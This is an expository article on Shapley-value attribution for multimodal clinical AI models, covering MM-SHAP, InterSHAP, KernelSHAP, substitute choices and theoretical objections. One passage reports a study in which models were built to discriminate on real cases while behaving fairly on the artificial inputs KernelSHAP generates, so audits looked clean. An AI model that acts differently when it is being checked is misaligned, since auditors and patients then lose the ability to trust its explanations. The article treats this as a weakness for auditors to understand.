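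In the worked example, these properties determine the shares uniquely. The gain in accuracy is the sum of three parts: 0.10 whenever the image is present, 0.30 whenever the text is present, and −0.05 when both are. The null-player property and efficiency assign the 0.10 to the image and the 0.30 to the text. By symmetry, the two inputs split the −0.05 equally. Additivity then gives the image 0.10 − 0.025 = 0.075 and the text 0.30 − 0.025 = 0.275. With two inputs, each Shapley value therefore includes half of the interaction, and the size of the interaction can't be worked out from the shares alone.

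### What the value function measures

The formula works with any value function v, so the choice of v determines what the shares mean. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) describes predictive performance as the usual choice when the players are modalities. Clinical studies also use the model's output for one patient. When they use performance, they measure it either on one fixed model or on models retrained for every subset.

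When the value function is one patient's predicted probability, a Shapley value of 0.12 for a brain scan means that the scan raised the patient's predicted risk by 12 percentage points, averaged over the orders in which inputs can be added. The patient's actual diagnosis isn't required for the calculation. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, used this approach to explain predictions of who would progress from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The data came from 307 people and covered six modalities, including MRI, amyloid PET and spinal-fluid tests. Kamalov also withheld up to four modalities from the model and filled the gaps in five ways. The missing modalities still received 12 to 23% of the total attribution, because the model responded to the filled-in values.

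When the value function is a fixed model's performance, the calculation requires labels, and a negative Shapley value means that the input made the model worse on average. A value near zero can result from a harmful effect and a helpful one that cancel out. *Lluna* (2026), a study of models that can work with missing modalities, includes an example from outside medicine, a task with sound, pictures and subtitles. The subtitles had a Shapley value of −0.007 nats (a unit of predictive information), but their interactions with the sound and the pictures were each about +0.029. The Shapley value includes half of each interaction, so the subtitles alone must have lowered performance by roughly 0.036, unless all three inputs also had a sizeable joint effect.

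The third option, retraining, measures what the data can contribute to new models. The largest clinical example is the HAIM study, *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* (Soenksen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which used records from 6,485 hospital patients with at least one chest radiograph. The records came from 11 sources in four modalities: tables, measurements over time, text and images. The researchers predicted ten chest findings, length of stay and death within 48 hours. For each task, they trained a separate model on every possible combination of sources, 14,324 models in all. They calculated Shapley values from the models' AUCs, with 0.5 as the value of having no data.

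Images contributed most to the chest diagnoses, and measurements over time contributed most to predicting death and length of stay. These results could help a hospital decide which data are worth connecting to a new system, but they don't show how much any one of the 14,324 models relies on its images.

Soenksen and colleagues also simplify the calculation of modality values by setting a modality's AUC to the average AUC of the models for its sources. A modality with one source at 0.80 and another at 0.60 therefore counts as 0.70, even if a model using both would reach 0.82.

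They suggest that a small or negative value points to a failure to extract information from a modality, and that developers might then drop the modality or change the extraction method. Overlap between modalities can also produce a small value. If the text in the worked example had reached 0.85 alone, the image's value would have fallen to 0.05, even though the image would be just as informative.

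### Too many subsets to test

With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one. Soenksen and colleagues used eleven sources for each of the two hospital outcomes, so they trained 2,047 models per outcome, one for every subset with at least one source. For the chest findings they used ten sources and trained 1,023 models per finding. The calculation takes much less computation for a fixed model, because the auditor only has to run it. Four modalities need 16 runs per patient, but an exact calculation over a total of 40 words and image patches needs about 1.1 trillion.

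The simplest shortcut is to sample random orders of the inputs. Each run starts with every input hidden, reveals them one at a time in a new random order, and records how much each one changes the output. An input's average change approaches its Shapley value as the number of runs grows.

KernelSHAP, a method from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), samples subsets and fits a straight-line model to the outputs:

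v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φ(*i*) for all inputs *i* in S

The fit gives each subset of *k* inputs a weight, which *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) writes as proportional to

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of subsets of that size. With four inputs, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fitted line has to match the model exactly at both ends.

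The two-input example shows that this regression produces Shapley values. The line must give 0.50 for no input and 0.85 for both, so the contributions have to add up to 0.35. Used alone, one input adds 0.10 and the other adds 0.30, which together are 0.05 too much. Subtracting 0.025 from each minimizes the squared error and leaves contributions of 0.075 and 0.275.

The result is exact if the regression includes every subset. If it includes only a sample of them, the result is an estimate, usually a better one than sampled orders give for the same number of runs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports much more accurate estimates from a penalised version of the regression for two decision trees, one using all of 10 features and the other using 3 of 100. However, KernelSHAP commonly assumes that the inputs are independent, so it may replace an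 omitted input with a value that makes no sense given the rest of the record, and sampling more subsets doesn't correct this.

Such approximations allow much finer divisions of a patient's record. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a study of Swedish cancer patients, treats each time step in the measurements and each token position in the clinical notes as a separate input. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

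### MM-SHAP: from words and patches to a modality share

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) wanted a measure of reliance that works whether or not the model is right. One reason is that accuracy can fail to show reliance in models that judge whether a caption matches a picture. For example, a model that compares a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat will correctly report a mismatch. If the photograph is missing, the model will probably still report a mismatch. Its accuracy would then be unchanged, so an accuracy-based score would put its reliance on the photograph at zero.

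MM-SHAP uses the model's output as the value function instead:

1. Divide the text into tokens and the image into patches. Parcalabescu and Frank adjusted the patch size so that there were about as many patches as tokens, usually 16.
2. Treat every token and every patch as one player, regardless of its modality.
3. Hide random sets of players and record the output each time. A mask marker replaces a hidden token, and zeros replace a hidden patch. For *p* players, Parcalabescu and Frank sampled 2*p* + 1 sets.
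4. Estimate each player's Shapley value from these outputs.
5. Remove the minus signs and add up the values within each modality, which gives Φ(text) and Φ(image).
6. Divide by the total: text share = Φ(text) / (Φ(text) + Φ(image)).

If two text tokens have values of +0.20 and −0.05, and two image patches have values of +0.10 and −0.15, the absolute values total 0.25 for each modality, so each has a 50% share. If the signs were kept, the image's total would be only −0.05, which would suggest that the model hardly used it, although both patches moved the output. However, taking absolute values loses the efficiency property. The signed values add up to the 0.10 change in the output, but the absolute values add up to 0.50, so the shares no longer divide the output.

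For a typical caption with about 40 players, step 3 takes 81 runs. This took 2 to 15 seconds per picture on a graphics card of the time, depending on the model. Estimates from so few runs are rough for a single example, but Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the errors largely average out over a dataset.

The MM-SHAP paper applied the method to six models from 2019 to 2021, none of them medical. On a test that pairs pictures with correct and subtly wrong captions, the average text share was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and 56 to 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies based on accuracy had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or images, and MM-SHAP found that this depended on the model.

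The shares also stayed almost constant when accuracy changed. On a counting task, LXMERT preferred the correct caption in 69.2% of cases, but in only 42.6% when the wrong captions contained small numbers, which are more common in training data. Its text share was 47.3% in the first case and 46.4% in the second. In another test, a version of ALBEF trained to answer questions accepted every wrong caption, and its text share was still about 63%. Parcalabescu and Frank take this stability as a sign that MM-SHAP measures how much a model uses each input, regardless of how well it performs. A score that is insensitive to the model's reliance would be just as stable, so the method also needs a test on a model whose reliance is known in advance.

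A follow-up, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), studied models that write their answers word by word, as medical vision-language models do. Text contributed more than images in every task. Images contributed significantly more when a model explained its answer than when it gave the answer, which is another reason not to judge a model's reliance on an input from its explanation.

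### InterSHAP: measuring what inputs do together

MM-SHAP has no separate figure for interactions. Wenderoth and colleagues provide one with InterSHAP, which treats whole modalities as players and calculates every subset exactly. For M modalities, it divides the interaction between modalities *i* and *j* into two equal entries, φ(*i*, *j*) and φ(*j*, *i*):

φ(*i*, *j*) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S with *i* and *j*) − v(S with *i*) − v(S with *j*) + v(S) ]

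The sum runs over all sets S that contain neither modality. A modality's own effect, φ(*i*, *i*), is its Shapley value minus its interaction entries. InterSHAP is the sum of the absolute interaction entries divided by the sum of all absolute entries.

In the accuracy example, the interaction of −0.05 splits into two entries of −0.025, while the image's own effect is 0.10 and the text's is 0.30. The interaction's share, using absolute values, is 0.05/0.45, or 11%. This percentage doesn't show whether the inputs overlapped or complemented each other, so a report should also give the signed entries.

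Wenderoth and colleagues use the model's predicted probabilities as the value function, so they don't need labels. To score a dataset, they average each signed entry over all patients and then take the absolute value, so opposite effects in different patients cancel. To score one patient, they take the absolute value of each entry directly.

#### Tests with a known answer

To validate the score, the researchers generated datasets of 20,000 cases from the exclusive-or rule (XOR), under which the label is 1 if exactly one of two hidden bits is 1. The score should be close to 100% if each modality holds one bit, because neither alone helps predict the label, and close to 0% if one modality holds both. They applied InterSHAP to the rule itself, where the answer is certain, and to neural networks trained on the data.

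| Where the information is | Rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| All in one modality | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Split between the two | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| The same in both | – | 38.6% |
| Nowhere (random labels) | – | 57.8% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the score works for two modalities. In the last row, the network had nothing to learn, but its output still depended on combinations of meaningless inputs. This shows that the score measures how a network uses its inputs, not how well it performs. Scores for single cases were less precise. They averaged 1.8% and 96.9% for the rule, and 85.8% for the network on split information, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points.

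The validation is weaker with more modalities. When the researchers split the information among three modalities, the trained network's score fell to 88.8%, and with four it fell to 64.1%. They give two reasons. Under their version of the rule for more than two bits, two bits that are both 1 are enough to determine the label, so the task no longer needs every modality. The networks also learned the task less well, and their F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 94.4 to 76.4.

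Wenderoth and colleagues can't rule out that InterSHAP itself contributed, and the formula suggests that it did. If an alarm sounds only when three tests are all positive, and a missing test counts as negative, its output depends entirely on the combination and the score should be 100%. Each of the six interaction entries is 1/4, but each test's Shapley value is only 1/3, which leaves −1/6 as its own effect. InterSHAP is therefore 1.5/2.0, or 75%. For the same kind of alarm with four tests, it is 67%. The index measures interactions only between pairs of modalities, so it can't represent a larger combination correctly. In an audit of three or more modalities, a score of 70% therefore doesn't prove that 30% of the behaviour came from single inputs.

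#### Two medical datasets

The first medical dataset contains RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells, which the network sorts into four types. The second, MIMIC-III, contains 36,212 records of intensive-care patients. Each record has 12 measurements taken every hour for a day and five fixed facts such as age. Wenderoth and colleagues compared how well a simple network and a more elaborate one, called MVAE, recognised one group of diagnosis codes and predicted mortality in six categories.

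| Task | Model | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type | Early fusion | 1.9% ± 0.4 |
| Cell type | Intermediate fusion | 1.5% ± 0.4 |
| Cell type | Late fusion | 0.4% ± 0.1 |
| Diagnosis group | Simple network | 1.2% ± 0.2 |
| Diagnosis group | MVAE | 6.8% ± 1.3 |
| Mortality | Simple network | 11.0% ± 0.5 |
| Mortality | MVAE | 12.3% ± 2.8 |

The decline from early to late fusion is what one would expect from the designs. For the intensive-care data, Wenderoth and colleagues report in the text that MVAE uses more interaction than the simple network, although a table caption states the reverse. The figures support the text's claim for the diagnosis task, but on mortality the gap is smaller than MVAE's standard deviation. Nobody knows the true amount of interaction in either dataset, so these results illustrate the method without validating it further.

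Cell types vary around the average of 1.9%. When the early-fusion network identified a cell as a B-lymphocyte progenitor, the inputs raised the predicted probability by 0.52, of which interactions accounted for 0.45. Wenderoth and colleagues say that both rare cell types depend largely on interactions, but for monocyte progenitors the interaction was only 0.12, compared with 0.60 for RNA alone. The dataset has only 97 B-lymphocyte progenitors, so the test set can have contained only a few of them.

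#### Interactions between a word and a patch

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, apply the same index to pairs of one token and one image patch. An exact calculation is infeasible, so they sample 128 sets of visible inputs, which takes about 70 seconds per example on a laptop. One of their models diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Positive interactions made up 54% of the total for a patient it correctly diagnosed with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, compared with 46% for a patient it misdiagnosed. In the correctly diagnosed patient, they lay around the eyes, the brow and the groove above the lip, where the syndrome has recognisable signs.

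Wang and Wang interpret the difference as one between good and poor integration of image and question. Two patients are too few to establish that, and the paper's everyday examples don't follow the pattern. A correct answer about whether two dogs were both white had 41% positive interactions, while a wrong answer about the colour of a bottle top had 62%.

### From a modality down to a single fact

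Clinicians will want to know which patient data produced a warning. If a model first summarises each modality separately, an auditor can divide the output among the modalities and then divide each modality's share among its features.

*Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models. A clinical use case* (van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to explain a model that predicts death within 30 days of hip-fracture surgery. The data covered 1,669 patients aged 71 or over, 131 of whom died. The model takes 76 facts known before surgery, a hip radiograph, a chest radiograph, vital signs during the operation and 17 groups of medication. A separate network condenses each of the first four modalities into 16 numbers, and a final network combines these with the medication data.

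In the first stage, the researchers calculated a Shapley value for each of the 81 numbers that enter the final network and added them up by modality. In the second stage, they divided the contribution of each of the 16 condensed numbers among the 76 original facts. If one condensed number raises the predicted risk by 0.10, and the patient's age accounts for 60% of that number's departure from its average, age's share is 0.06. Age's total contribution is the sum of its shares over all 16 numbers. The contributions of the 76 facts therefore add up to that of their modality.

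| Modality | Share (± standard deviation) | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known before surgery | 70.3% ± 10.6 | 0.78 |
| Vital signs | 10.4% ± 10.5 | 0.49 |
| Chest radiograph | 7.3% ± 8.3 | 0.50 |
| Hip radiograph | 7.0% ± 6.0 | 0.50 |
| Medication | 5.0% ± 2.0 | – |

The two radiographs and the vital signs together received a quarter of the attribution, although a network given only one of these inputs did no better than guessing. The full model's AUC was 0.78, the same as with the preoperative facts alone. The shares may still accurately reflect what the model relies on, because uninformative inputs will affect the output of a model that has learned chance patterns. Van de Beld and colleagues found signs of such overfitting in the models that used the preoperative facts or the vital signs. As with the chest film's 59% share in Gapp and colleagues' network, these shares don't measure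 how useful an input is for prediction.

For one patient, the model predicted an 80.7% risk of death. The facts known before surgery contributed 46 points, including 8 from needing help to get out of bed, and no other modality contributed more than 3. These points are on the model's own scale. Only 7.8% of patients died, but the model's average prediction on the training data was 36.2%, probably because the training gave extra weight to deaths. A doctor who took the 8 points as an increase in the patient's actual risk would greatly overestimate that increase.

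The same approach can divide credit within one modality. An MRI scan of a brain tumour usually includes several *contrasts*, images of the same tissue taken with different settings or after an injection of dye. In *Here Comes the Explanation*, Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues (2025) treated four contrasts as players in models that outline tumours, using scans from 1,351 patients. Their main value function was the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's and equals 1 when the two match exactly.

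Four network designs reached nearly the same average Dice score, from 0.780 to 0.788, but differed in how they used the contrasts. The T1 image with dye and the FLAIR image, which makes swelling easier to see, had the highest Shapley values in both U-Net, a convolutional network, and Swin-UNETR, a transformer. The T1 image without dye contributed more to Swin-UNETR than to U-Net. In one patient whose tumour Swin-UNETR outlined much better than U-Net did, the T1 image with dye had a value of −0.09 for Swin-UNETR, meaning that adding it made the outline worse on average over the possible orders of adding contrasts. Across all patients, though, it was among the most valuable contrasts.

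Ren and colleagues trained each design on five different splits of the data, and the Shapley values changed from split to split. Swin-UNETR's value for the T1 image without dye exceeded U-Net's by about 0.02 to 0.16, depending on the split. The researchers call Swin-UNETR the most consistent design because four of the 40 comparisons of its Dice-based values between splits showed no significant difference. Those four were all for the image with dye, and the other 36 showed significant differences. With so many patients, even small differences can be significant, but a change from 0.02 to 0.16 is large. A hospital that retrains its model on new data therefore can't assume that the old shares still apply, even if the design and accuracy stay the same.

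## How Shapley shares can misstate what a model uses

Shapley values always add up to the total, so every input gets a share even when the total can't sensibly be divided. Two models that use their inputs in opposite ways can have the same shares. The shares for a given model can also change with the auditor's choices.

### Equal shares from opposite behaviour

The table shows two imaginary models that take an image and text. The value function is accuracy.

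| | Redundant inputs | Joint use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither input | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Image's share | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if the image is removed | 0 | 0.40 |
| Interaction | −0.30 | +0.40 |

When two inputs are redundant, whichever is added first raises accuracy by 0.30 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.15. A hospital that read this value as the loss in accuracy without the image would expect a 15-point drop when an upload failed, but accuracy wouldn't fall at all. When the model needs both inputs together, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.40, so each has a Shapley value of 0.20. A failed upload would then lower accuracy by 40 points, twice what the Shapley value suggests.

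The symmetry property requires the equal split because the two inputs are interchangeable in both models. The best defence of Shapley values is that they are meant to divide credit, not to predict what happens when one input is removed. The interaction between the inputs does distinguish the two models, and with only two modalities an audit can report all four accuracies: with both inputs, with each alone, and with neither.

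Single predictions have the same problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies independent measurements, each with an average of zero. With two measurements, a patient with values of 6 and 0.5 gets an output of 3. Replacing either measurement with its average makes the expected output zero, so each gets a Shapley share of 1.5. Yet raising the first measurement by 1 adds 0.5 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 6. Kumar and colleagues trace this to the additivity property, which suits models that add up separate effects but has no obvious justification for other models. The equal split is defensible because the output depends on both measurements, but it doesn't show which one the prediction is more sensitive to.

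### A sign that depends on the substitute

The model in the earlier worked example had an accuracy of 0.50 with no input, 0.60 with the image, 0.80 with the text and 0.85 with both. The 0.60 depends on what the auditor substitutes for the missing text. A different filler might lower the accuracy with the image alone to 0.45 or 0.40.

| Accuracy, image only | Image adds when first | Image adds when second | Image's Shapley value | Text's Shapley value |
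|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.350 |
| 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.025 | 0.375 |

The model and its accuracy on complete data are the same in every row, and removing the image always costs five points. A Shapley value of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the image, and a negative one doesn't show that the image harms the complete model. (The table keeps the accuracy with no input at 0.50, although a new filler for the text could change that as well.)

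One reply, which Kumar and colleagues take from Merrick and Taly, is that Shapley values explain why the model gave this output rather than the output for some reference case. Values calculated with two different substitutes then answer two different questions, and both answers can be right. This works if the reference is a case that a clinician might want to compare with, such as a typical patient without the disease. It is much less convincing if the reference is a blank field that never appeared in the model's training data. An auditor should repeat the calculation with several substitutes and report any change in sign.

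### Inputs that rise and fall together

For data in a patient's record, the usual substitute is a value from other patients, who can be chosen in two ways. Suppose a model uses only creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and outputs 0.80 if creatinine is raised and 0.20 if it is normal. Urea, another kidney marker, is in the record, but the model does not use it. Suppose too that half of the hospital's patients have both markers raised and the other half have neither raised.

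An *interventional* value function fills in the missing inputs from patients drawn at random, whatever the known inputs are. A *conditional* one draws only from patients who match the known inputs:

interventional: v(S) = average of *f*(known values, values from random patients)

conditional: v(S) = average of *f* over patients who share the known values

For a patient with both markers raised, the results are:

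| Known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Urea | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Creatinine | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Urea's Shapley value | 0 | 0.15 |
| Creatinine's Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The conditional method credits urea because raised urea means that creatinine is raised too. It gives the same four values for the model with redundant inputs, so the values can't show that this model uses only one of the two markers.

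Conditional Shapley values can also give credit to an unused feature when the data are real. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The model did not include body mass index. Its interventional Shapley value was zero, but the conditional method gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features.

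The interventional method's weakness is that it runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs. In the kidney example, it pairs a raised urea with a normal creatinine, and the model's output for such pairs affects the shares. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP generates. As a result, the explanations looked fair.

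Researchers have argued for both methods. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum hold that the conditional method confuses association with causation, and they recommend the interventional method for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional method for risk management because the interventional one can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. Chen and colleagues report that Frye and others also object to the interventional method, because it creates impossible data points. Kumar and colleagues see the choice as a catch-22 and a reason against using Shapley values for this purpose at all.

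Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. They first tested a linear model that predicts loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to their averages, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value, and the predicted risk fell much faster in the interventional order than in the conditional one. This result was guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average. Their second test simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because conditional values spread credit across correlated genes.

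Reliance is a property of the trained model, so auditing it requires the interventional method. Suppose one model uses creatinine and another uses urea. Their predictions agree for every patient in the imaginary hospital, so the conditional method can't tell them apart. The interventional method would show which marker each model uses, which matters when a laboratory error makes one of the markers wrong. The conditional method is better suited to checking whether a model could reconstruct a field its developers left out, such as race, from the fields they kept.

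Some methods fall between interventional and conditional Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one that computes interventional values but fills in missing features only with realistic combinations, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a decomposition that unites the two kinds. Conditional values are hard to compute because the auditor has to model how the inputs depend on each other, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out. For a scan and a written report, this would mean generating plausible scans for every partial report. A method's name doesn't always show which kind it computes. KernelSHAP is conditional by definition, but Kumar and colleagues class it as interventional because of how it fills in missing features.

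### How finely the auditor divides an image

A record may have ten fields and a scan millions of pixels, so the auditor has to decide what counts as one input. This choice can reverse the result. For example, in the earlier model with redundant inputs, the auditor could keep the text as one player and divide the image into nine patches.

- If any single patch is enough for the model to reach 0.80, the first player to arrive gets all the credit. The text comes first in one order out of ten, so its value is 0.03 and the patches together get 0.27. The image's share is 90%.
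- If the model needs all nine patches, the image gets credit only when the text comes last, which also happens in one order out of ten. The image's share is 10%.

If the whole image is one player and the whole text is the other, the image's share is 50% whether the model needs both or can answer from either one alone. MM-SHAP divides the image into about as many patches as there are words, but the shares can still mislead. If the model can answer from any single patch, but needs every word to answer from the text, the image gets almost all the credit.

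Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for duplicated features. If a hospital's software supplies the same image twice and the auditor counts both copies as players, three players share the credit in the redundant case. The two copies together then get two thirds of it, though the second copy gives the model no new information.

The best reply is to treat whole modalities as the players, then divide each modality's credit among its parts. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping by proving that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed in those cases. The auditor still chooses the groups and should list them in the report.

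Some studies explain each input with a different method, so the results have no common scale. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) explains the clinical record with SHAP and the MRI scan with Grad-CAM++, which produces a heat map. Each result may be useful, but readers cannot add them up to see how much the model relied on the scan. The record's SHAP values also differed between two ways of fusing the same inputs, so each set of values describes the record's role in one particular network.

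### Opposing signs in an oral-lesion model

Shapley shares can depend heavily on plus and minus signs, as they do for a model that screens for lesions that may become oral cancer. *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which was trained on 2,650 pairs of images from 667 people. Each pair consists of a white-light photograph and one that records the tissue's own fluorescence. The full model also uses 23 yes-or-no questionnaire items and reached an AUC of 0.952.

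The paper explains the model's predictions for three patients it correctly flagged. For one of them, the white-light image counted against a lesion and the fluorescence image counted towards one. The questionnaire contributed the least of the three inputs, and the paper calls it the tie-breaker.

In an invented example with the same pattern, the model's average output is 0.48 and it flags patients who score above 0.50. For one patient, the fluorescence image adds 0.20, the white-light image subtracts 0.19 and the questionnaire adds 0.03. The total is 0.52, so the model flags the patient.

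| How the auditor totals the two images | Images | Questionnaire | Images' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the signs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Ignoring the signs | 0.39 | 0.03 | 93% |

As in MM-SHAP, absolute values keep opposing effects from cancelling. But a reader who saw only "93% images" would not learn that the images disagreed, which is the most useful fact about this patient. Calling the questionnaire a "tie-breaker" also overstates its role. If the contributions simply add up, removing the fluorescence image would have changed the decision too.

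Across all patients, current tobacco use had the most influence of the 23 questionnaire items. You et al. take this ranking's agreement with epidemiology as support for the model's reasoning. However, the reference labels came from a specialist who combined the examination with risk factors and patient history, so the model may have learned how that specialist weighs smoking. Some items also record what the examiner sees, such as white or red plaques and ulcers that don't heal, so the questionnaire overlaps with the images and its Shapley share doesn't reflect patient history alone. You et al. acknowledge that SHAP doesn't establish causes and that its reliability depends on the reference data.

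### Scores against a patient who cannot exist

Many studies compute Shapley values on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a network condenses each modality. Nguyen, Woods and colleagues (2026) did this in *APOEFormer* for a model that predicts whether a person carries APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The model uses eight modalities, including structural MRI, blood metabolites and gut bacteria, from only 23 people. They ran KernelSHAP with 200 samples per patient, replaced missing embedding values with zeros, and averaged the absolute Shapley values over patients and over the numbers in each embedding.

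Each step adds uncertainty. The model's encoders scale every embedding to a length of one, so no patient's data can produce the all-zero vector used as the reference. If the embeddings have more than 25 numbers each, eight embeddings require over 200 Shapley values, which 200 samples can't determine without further assumptions. Averaging absolute values also ignores cancellation. Two numbers that contribute +0.10 and −0.10 have no net effect, but their average absolute value is 0.10, twice that of two numbers that contribute +0.05 each. Adding up the signed values for each patient, then averaging the absolute totals over patients, would avoid this.

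Blood metabolites had the highest Shapley score, 0.449. Routine laboratory tests scored 0.357 and gut bacteria 0.346, both ahead of structural MRI. When Nguyen and colleagues used one modality at a time, metabolites were 62% accurate and MRI 55%, while laboratory tests and gut bacteria were 50% accurate, the rate expected from guessing on the balanced test sets. They conclude that blood data are the main source of predictive signal. The evidence for this is weak for laboratory tests, because their high Shapley score shows at most that they changed the model's output. The gap between 62% and 50% amounts to about five predictions, since the test sets had four people each and there were ten overlapping runs.

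The full model classified 18 of the 23 people correctly. Always answering "non-carrier" would have been correct for 14, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). Readers might learn little about the biology of APOE4 even from a faithful explanation of this model.

A separate test of single laboratory values raises the same problem of which value to substitute. The researchers set each value to zero in its original units and then standardised it. If haemoglobin averages 14 g/dL with a standard deviation of 1.4, zero is ten standard deviations below average, but for a measurement with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, it is only two below. The ranking may therefore favour values that vary little between people relative to their average, regardless of what the model has learned about them.

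### What the theoretical objections prove

Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant feature even without correlated inputs or poor substitutes, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

Their first example can be restated as an alarm that sounds for a positive CT in patients over 50 and for a positive plain film in younger patients. A 60-year-old with a negative CT and a positive film triggers no alarm, and changing the film result would not alter that. If all eight combinations of age group, CT result and film result are equally common, the average output is 0.50, and this patient's Shapley values are −0.375 for the CT, −0.25 for age and +0.125 for the film. The film gets credit because a positive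 film raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.75 when the patient's age is unknown.

A Shapley value averages over orders in which the age is added before the film and orders in which it is added after, so the film can receive a share of the alarm even though it is irrelevant once the age is fixed. An auditor who wants to know what decided this patient's result needs to know whether the film matters with the age fixed, and can find out by changing only the film and running the model again.

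Huang and Marques-Silva also found that relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero, and that the common SHAP software almost never ranked features in the same order as the exact calculation. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that for any number of yes-or-no inputs, there are functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens with trained clinical models. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative score based on listing every minimal set. It gives irrelevant features zero but is hard to compute for complex models.

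*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest result, which covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP. Completeness, another name for the efficiency property, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

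Suppose a model's only input is a patient's potassium level, its output for that patient is 0.60, and its average output over the reference patients is 0.40. The attribution is the difference, 0.20. It is the same whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near this patient's level, because the model's behaviour at other levels can always bring the average to 0.40. The theorem extends this to many inputs, showing that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any behaviour near the patient can occur together with any attribution. A test for that behaviour that uses only the attribution and has to work for every model in the class can't beat guessing, since its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1.

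This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked how well attribution methods could show whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did so on images. The image tests used single pixels, and none of the networks was a multimodal clinical model.

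The theorem rules out certain conclusions from a Shapley value, even one calculated correctly, such as that an attribution of zero means no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival results. They recommend stating the question exactly and querying the model many times. For a watermark of ten pixels on a radiograph, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. Removing or swapping a whole modality is the same kind of query and needs far fewer runs, but it shows only how the output changes with the particular substitute used.

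A preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns feature rankings across several models. If two equally accurate models use correlated features in opposite ways, no full ranking can be the same for both and faithful to each. This matters to a developer who retrains every month, but less to an auditor of one installed model, because the ranking should change when the model does.

### Models whose contributions separate by design

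Developers can also build the model so that each input's contribution is separate. The simplest design is a form of late fusion that adds a score computed from the image to one computed from the record. This design can't represent interactions between the two inputs, so there are none for the Shapley calculation to divide.

In *Quantifying contributions within multimodal fusion for clinical decisions* (2026), researchers at Oxford describe contribution-based fusion, a method with a similar aim. It combines measurements taken from an image with clinical data to screen for developmental dysplasia of the hip, and reports how much each modality and each measurement contributed to the decision. The paper reports that the method classifies patients at least as well as established fusion methods. Measurements also have an advantage over embeddings because a clinician can check them against the image.

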